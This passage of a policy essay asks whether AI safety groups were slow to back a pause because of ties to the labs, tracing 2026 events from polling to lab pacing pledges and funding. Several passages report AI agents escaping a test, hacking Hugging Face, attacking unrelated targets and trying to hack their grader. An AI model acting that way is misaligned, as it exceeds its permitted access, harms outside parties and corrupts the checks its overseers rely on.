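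Other violence that month had little to do with pause campaigns. Within two days, two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, fired shots at Altman's house. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes a local councilman in Indiana who found 13 bullet holes at his home and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS." Most prominent safety advocates condemned the attack on Altman, while many people on Instagram cheered it. The anger extended well beyond people who read essays about extinction, and safety groups would not have removed it by staying silent.

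The Center for AI Safety had already reacted to this kind of danger. It hired John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted with him little more than two weeks later, when clips surfaced from a podcast in which he had said people should respond to the AI race by marching to the labs and setting fire to them. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. The quick decision shows that the center guarded its reputation carefully, but almost any charity would have distanced itself from talk of arson, so the episode does little to explain why the center did not ask for a slowdown sooner.

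### What the public wanted

If voters supported a pause, politicians had less reason to treat it as extreme. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that in 2023 she asked AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause because the idea had polled so well after the open letter. They told her that a pause was almost impossible, technically and politically, and that the public might agree with it but did not care about it enough.

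Their answer was reasonable, because politicians can ignore a policy that most people favor if few will change their vote over it. A person who has just heard of a six-month pause may tell a pollster that it sounds sensible, then forget about it.

Later polls show widespread unease about AI, but not necessarily support for a slowdown. Sacks himself cited a survey in which only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83 percent of people in China. An NBC News poll in early 2026 found that AI had a lower net favorability rating among American voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Respondents could be worried about jobs or surveillance and want new laws on those instead of a halt to training.

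Warning about extinction also seems to be a weak way to get people to act. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized study of 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

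The same essay contrasts PauseAI's largest march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. Signing a petition is much easier than marching through London, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But the randomized study supports the same conclusion.

Some campaigners concluded that they should start with what people already care about. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with organized groups of voters. He said Congress would address AI regardless, and that the groups that took part would shape the law.

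Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a badly run popular movement could damage what he considers safety advocates' best assets, their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A coalition built on concerns about child safety and data centers might also drop measures against extinction from its demands. These risks give someone who takes extinction seriously a reason to avoid mass campaigns, regardless of what the labs want.

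Public attention can change quickly, however. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that found AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September 2026 than over the whole previous year. The experts Elmore spoke to were probably right that voters cared little about AI in 2023, but they were wrong if they thought this wouldn't change.

### Groups with no stake in the labs

Gabriel Alfour, Leahy's co-author in 2023, later devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators directly. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that most AI policy organizations and think tanks care a lot about respectability and the Overton window. He thinks they misunderstand the problem, because most politicians have never heard the case that superintelligence could cause extinction, and so have not rejected it. A technical researcher commenting on *Holly Elmore's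 Shortform* similarly wrote that the policy professionals they had met in the field were always "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause.

Both descriptions cover a whole profession, including people with no lab shares, no relatives at a lab and no need for access to models. Their jobs depend on officials returning their calls, which is enough to make them cautious. The main advantage of the political explanation is that it accounts for caution among these people, which lab ties cannot directly explain. But neither Alfour nor the researcher compared people with and without lab ties, so we don't know whether ties made the caution worse.

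A funder can also pass its caution on to the groups it funds. Suppose a think tank has no connection to any lab but gets most of its budget from Good Ventures, and its director avoids the word "pause" because the donor dislikes controversy. The director may not know whether the donor is worried about Congress or about Anthropic. Fear of a political backlash explains the director's silence in the first case, but in the second the cause is the donor's tie to a lab.

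Fear of a backlash did not stop every organization. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023 and kept working on legislation. Levin, who was wary of radical demands, thought both the institute and more moderate groups had probably been important to the EU's AI Act. This is only one case, but it suggests an organization could ask for a pause and still influence a major law.

Political fear is also a better explanation for keeping quiet than for withholding money. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors and had, in the previous year, helped move tens of millions of dollars from sources other than Good Ventures. It referred projects to those donors when Good Ventures was the wrong funder, sometimes because a group did not want a funder with connections to AI companies. It could have introduced a pause campaign to one of them without attaching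 Moskovitz's name to it. Nobody appears to have said publicly that it did.

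## Were they waiting for the right moment, or for the labs?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares trying to make AI safe by studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

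A safety organization could hold this view without caring about Anthropic's profits. Carl Shulman had already made a similar case for pausing later. Campaigners could also lose credibility by asking too early. Holden Karnofsky feared that after a failed pause, people might decide the first alarm was false. If they did, they might not listen to a second.

Amodei's claim about 2023 is too strong, though. Karnofsky, his brother-in-law, wrote in October 2023 that existing models already gave researchers a huge amount to study. A pause could also have been used to develop the shared safety rules and outside audits that the March 2023 letter called for. Amodei's first step in September 2026 was to promise outside evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic that its employees have. Labs and auditors could have started working out such arrangements in 2023, whatever the models could do.

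### When to pause and when to ask

Even if 2026 was a better time to pause than 2023, campaigners may still have been right to start asking in 2023. As an invented example, suppose the world will accept only one six-month pause, which would have produced 6 units of useful safety research in 2023 and would produce 30 in 2026. If a campaign begun in 2023 raises the chance of getting the 2026 pause from 10 to 20 percent, it doubles the expected research from 3 units to 6, although nobody pauses in 2023. If the early campaign instead looks like a false alarm and cuts the chance to 5 percent, the expected research falls to 1.5 units. The disagreement is therefore about whether early campaigning builds support or wastes it.

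PauseAI's leaders think campaigning early builds support, because a movement has to exist before a political opening comes. Amodei supplied some of the evidence for their view in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. He noted that AI now wrote most of the code at the big labs, although four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line. If politics is that slow, safety groups needed a long head start, though Amodei was not telling them that they should have campaigned sooner.

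By September he feared that in 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. An organization that waited for a warning like that before building public support would have had at most a year.

Coefficient Giving applies similar reasoning to its grants. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explains that organizations need time to hire and plan, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years." The same is true of protest movements. PauseAI had expected its money to run out in October 2026, the month after public attention to AI's dangers jumped.

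Governments can sometimes move quickly, which helps the case for waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommended outside evaluators across the industry. Both followed within months of the summer's alarming incidents. But a country commits to much less by setting up a hotline than by agreeing to stop training models, so the speed of the hotline is little evidence of how quickly countries could agree to stop.

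There is little sign that the people who asked early for a pause had lost their credibility by 2026. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that February, said in September that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The institute may not have influenced his decision.

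### Conditions named in advance

An organization that was sincerely waiting for the right moment could have described that moment in advance. The best-known promise of this kind came from a lab, Anthropic, which committed in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed the commitment in February 2026, a few months before it began warning that AI might soon advance beyond human control.

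Some individuals in the safety field also named conditions for supporting a pause. Shulman's was that AI should be doing much of the work of improving AI, which was close to happening by the middle of 2026. In June, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic said Claude was writing 80 percent of its code, proposing research directions and solving open-ended problems. In September, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement when the AI needs little human help. Shulman had named his condition years before, so he cannot have invented it to excuse a delay. It is not established whether he supported a pause once the condition was nearly met.

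Trevor Levin, probably of Open Philanthropy, named a different condition in 2024. He advised starting with small laws, but exempted people who expected dangerous AI within about three years. Coefficient Giving's update on its grants suggests that some of his likely colleagues now qualify for this exemption. Its author writes that many experts now think AI could transform the world within the next few years, that the author's own estimate has also shortened, and that "the world isn't ready for it." The update does not mention a pause or a slowdown.

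Levin and Shulman were speaking for themselves. It is not established whether Coefficient Giving, METR or Redwood Research ever said publicly what would make them support a pause. If they did not, outsiders cannot tell whether they were waiting in good faith or never intended to support one.

### What the labs asked for, from June to September

The labs changed their public position in steps. In June, Anthropic asked only that the world have the option to slow down or pause, though Semafor described this as a call for a slowdown.

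On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models, and the two came about a week apart. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on July 28. One early version carried 1,171 names, and a later copy has 1,386. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not ask it to use those tools.

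Several of them wanted more than the statement called for. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supported pacing, though the article's headline goes further than the statement did.

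OpenAI then halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted a post on September 6 in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the July statement. He did not think any lab had solved control and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs agreed on shared safety standards.

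Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later, on September 8. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were genuine but believed that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans.

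Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superhuman AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He still worked at Anthropic when he wrote this, so even employment, the closest kind of tie to a lab, did not stop him from saying how dangerous he thought the work was, though he did not ask the company to halt it.

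Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12. He wanted Anthropic and its rivals to improve their models more slowly, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." First, companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

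Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he also wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks." That remark and Pachocki's post show that OpenAI was already moving toward pacing, although the timing makes it look as if Coxon pushed the chief executives into their statements. He may have affected when they spoke and how many people listened.

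### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, a firmer measure than pacing. Coxon spoke to them.

In his next essay, published on November 30, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed that people could build it safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe differently, "we would stop." This conditional promise has no measurable condition and depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 promise at least named levels of capability and the safeguards each required.

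Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial when the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens.

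Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Anyone who kept quiet about a slowdown to protect the value of Anthropic shares may therefore have overestimated the risk, at least from a short, voluntary delay. Investors would probably react differently to a law that stopped all training for years.

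Amodei proposed that lawmakers limit recursive self-improvement by making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, during which it could still use older models, but not the new one, for research on making future models more capable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström called the offer inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that reaching a critical level of capability takes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Under the rule Anthropic has adopted, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Under the law Amodei wants, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is near the extra year or two that he had said would greatly reduce the risk. By that standard,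 the law might buy enough time, but Anthropic's rule would not. The rule would add less than 84 days if the company would have spent part of each wait testing the model anyway.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more favorable to the essay. He strongly agreed with Amodei that federal rules should leave states free to go further and should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the standard of safety that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate." Mowshowitz and Häggström both said within two days that they wanted more than the labs were offering.

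### Where safety organizations stood

If lab ties were holding organizations back, we should expect them to have followed the labs, asking for an option in June, tools in July and a slower pace after September 12. An organization that moved before the labs or asked for more than they did is evidence against this explanation. The table shows what is known about each organization.

| Organization | Date in 2026 | What it said or did | Compared with the labs |
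|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, MIRI, PauseAI | Before June | Already wanted a pause, shutdown or ban | Earlier and stronger |
| AI Futures Project | July 9 | Asked for a delay of superintelligence until 2040 | After the June post, before the July statement; stronger than both |
| Guidelight AI Standards, Encode AI | July 28 | Gave organizational support to the lab employees' statement | Same time and same demand |
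| 80,000 Hours | June 29 and July 27–28 | Recorded podcast episodes about slowing AI | Its own position is not established |
| METR | August 26 | Published an investigation of the Hugging Face hack | Its position on a slowdown is not established |
| Redwood Research | Summer | Helped to investigate the hack | Its position on a slowdown is not established |
| Coefficient Giving | September 3, and an undated update | Interview and update with no call for a slowdown or pause | Any position taken elsewhere is not established |
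| Center for AI Safety | Start date not established | Asked for a global slowdown through #TeamHuman | Could be before or after the labs |

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is the clearest case of an organization that went beyond the labs in the summer. It wanted to slow AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The group called for this twelve days before OpenAI disclosed the hack and two months before the chief executives endorsed slower development. But it was already known for its alarm about AI, having published a bleak forecast the year before, so we can learn little from it about organizations that had been more cautious or had more to lose.

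80,000 Hours, the career advice group, was at least willing to discuss whether governments should slow AI development while researchers work out which safety methods they can trust. The question came up in an episode recorded on June 29 (Reed, 2026) with Geoffrey Irving, whose new research group, Resolution, received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million. Irving thought the labs' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

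A month later, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) devoted an episode to "Plan A," under which the United States and China would agree to slow down. Their recording began the day before the employees released their statement, so they chose the topic without waiting for it. The plan also shows how loosely people use the word "slowdown," since economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. An organization could endorse Plan A and still disagree with PauseAI about almost everything that should happen next.

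Guidelight and Encode both helped organize the lab employees' statement, which complicates the idea that labs lead and nonprofits follow. Wang treats their role as part of an effective altruist plot, noting, for example, that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, another funder in the movement, from 2024 to 2025. The alleged plot is unconvincing, but if nonprofits helped the labs' staff speak, other nonprofits that later repeated the message were partly repeating their own field's idea.

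This is also the best recent evidence for working with the labs. More than a thousand employees, including chief scientists at rival companies, publicly asked for ways to slow AI down, which a group known for blocking office doors would have struggled to organize. Working with the labs may also have weakened the request. Several signatories wanted an actual slowdown, but fewer of their colleagues might have signed a call for one.

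In his September essay, Amodei cited METR's investigation for the claim that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective," attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. He gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. METR therefore helped to change a lab leader's mind, or at least gave him an argument, before any chief executive had proposed a slower pace.

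He also named METR as the kind of group that should have evaluators inside every lab. If labs adopted his plan, METR would gain access and influence that it would not get from a pause. Unlike PauseAI, METR therefore has an interest in the labs' version of a slowdown, though it may well believe that embedded evaluators are the best policy available.

### What Coefficient Giving did with its money

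Smith interviewed Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in the last days of August, after the break-outs and before Coxon's resignation. Berger said philanthropy should help build guardrails for AI because government was slow, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. He did not call for a pause or a slowdown, but Smith did not ask him about either, so the interview is weak evidence of what he thinks about them.

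The grantmaking update is more revealing because it shows how the funder acts when it believes time is short. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August. Only 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The head of grantmaking wrote that the main limit was staff time. Neither money nor slow procedures were holding the funder back.

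PauseAI said in June that it needed about $3.5 million to run its first paid campaigns, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed on an average day in August. Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for urgency, including the speed of AI progress and the growth in labs' revenue, would justify a campaign for more time at least as well as they justify new research institutes. Timing therefore cannot explain a decision to fund the institutes but not a campaign in 2026, unless the funder thinks a campaign would come too late.

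The update names only a few of the funder's largest grants, mostly for research, and the funder may also have paid for unmentioned political work. It had recently hired someone to lead its AI policy grants in Washington. It was also encouraging employees of the leading AI companies to leave and start their own safety projects, and offering to fund them. A funder mainly concerned with keeping the labs happy would not so publicly encourage their staff to leave.

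### Who knew what, and when

Evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous reached everyone in the same few months that the labs changed their position. In its June post, Anthropic told the public that Claude was doing much of the company's research work and said the world might need to slow down. An organization that changed its mind the next day could have been reacting to either the news about Claude or Anthropic's view.

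The labs also see the evidence first. Anthropic's staff knew how much code Claude was writing before the company announced it, and OpenAI had discussed slower development for weeks before Altman mentioned it publicly. If outsiders spoke publicly about a slowdown after the labs did, they may have been waiting for permission or have learned of the evidence later.

The dates partly separate these possibilities. Most of the new evidence, including METR's investigation, was public by the end of August. Coxon's resignation drew the public's attention on September 8, and the biggest labs endorsed slower development on September 12. An organization that changed its position in July or August was probably responding to the evidence. One that had read the same evidence but changed its position only in mid-September was more likely reacting to the labs or to the sudden public interest, but those came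 too close together to tell which.

The most useful missing fact about the Center for AI Safety is when it started collecting signatures for a global slowdown. If it began before June, it supported the policy before the labs did. If it began after September 12, its record would fit the charge that lab ties delayed its support quite well, although its attack on Anthropic in November shows that it was willing to offend that company by then.

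If Coefficient Giving had held back from supporting a slowdown only for fear of offending the labs, it should have found it easy to support one after September 12, when the labs themselves were asking for it. If it turns out that the funder still didn't call for a slowdown that autumn, doubt about the policy or worry about the backlash then under way would be a better explanation than lab ties alone.

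Supporting a slowdown instead of a pause does not prove that an organization was following the labs, because people who worried about compute overhang in 2023 already had a reason to prefer slower development. An organization that made this argument before June 2026 did not get it from Anthropic, though one that first made it in September might have.

Supporting a pause still puts an organization at odds with the labs, because Amodei rejected one again on November 30. The Straits Times reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to suspend AI development until the country has a federal AI regulator. An organization that thinks the danger has arrived can endorse that bill or explain why it would not help. Anthropic has not done either first, which would have made it easier for others.
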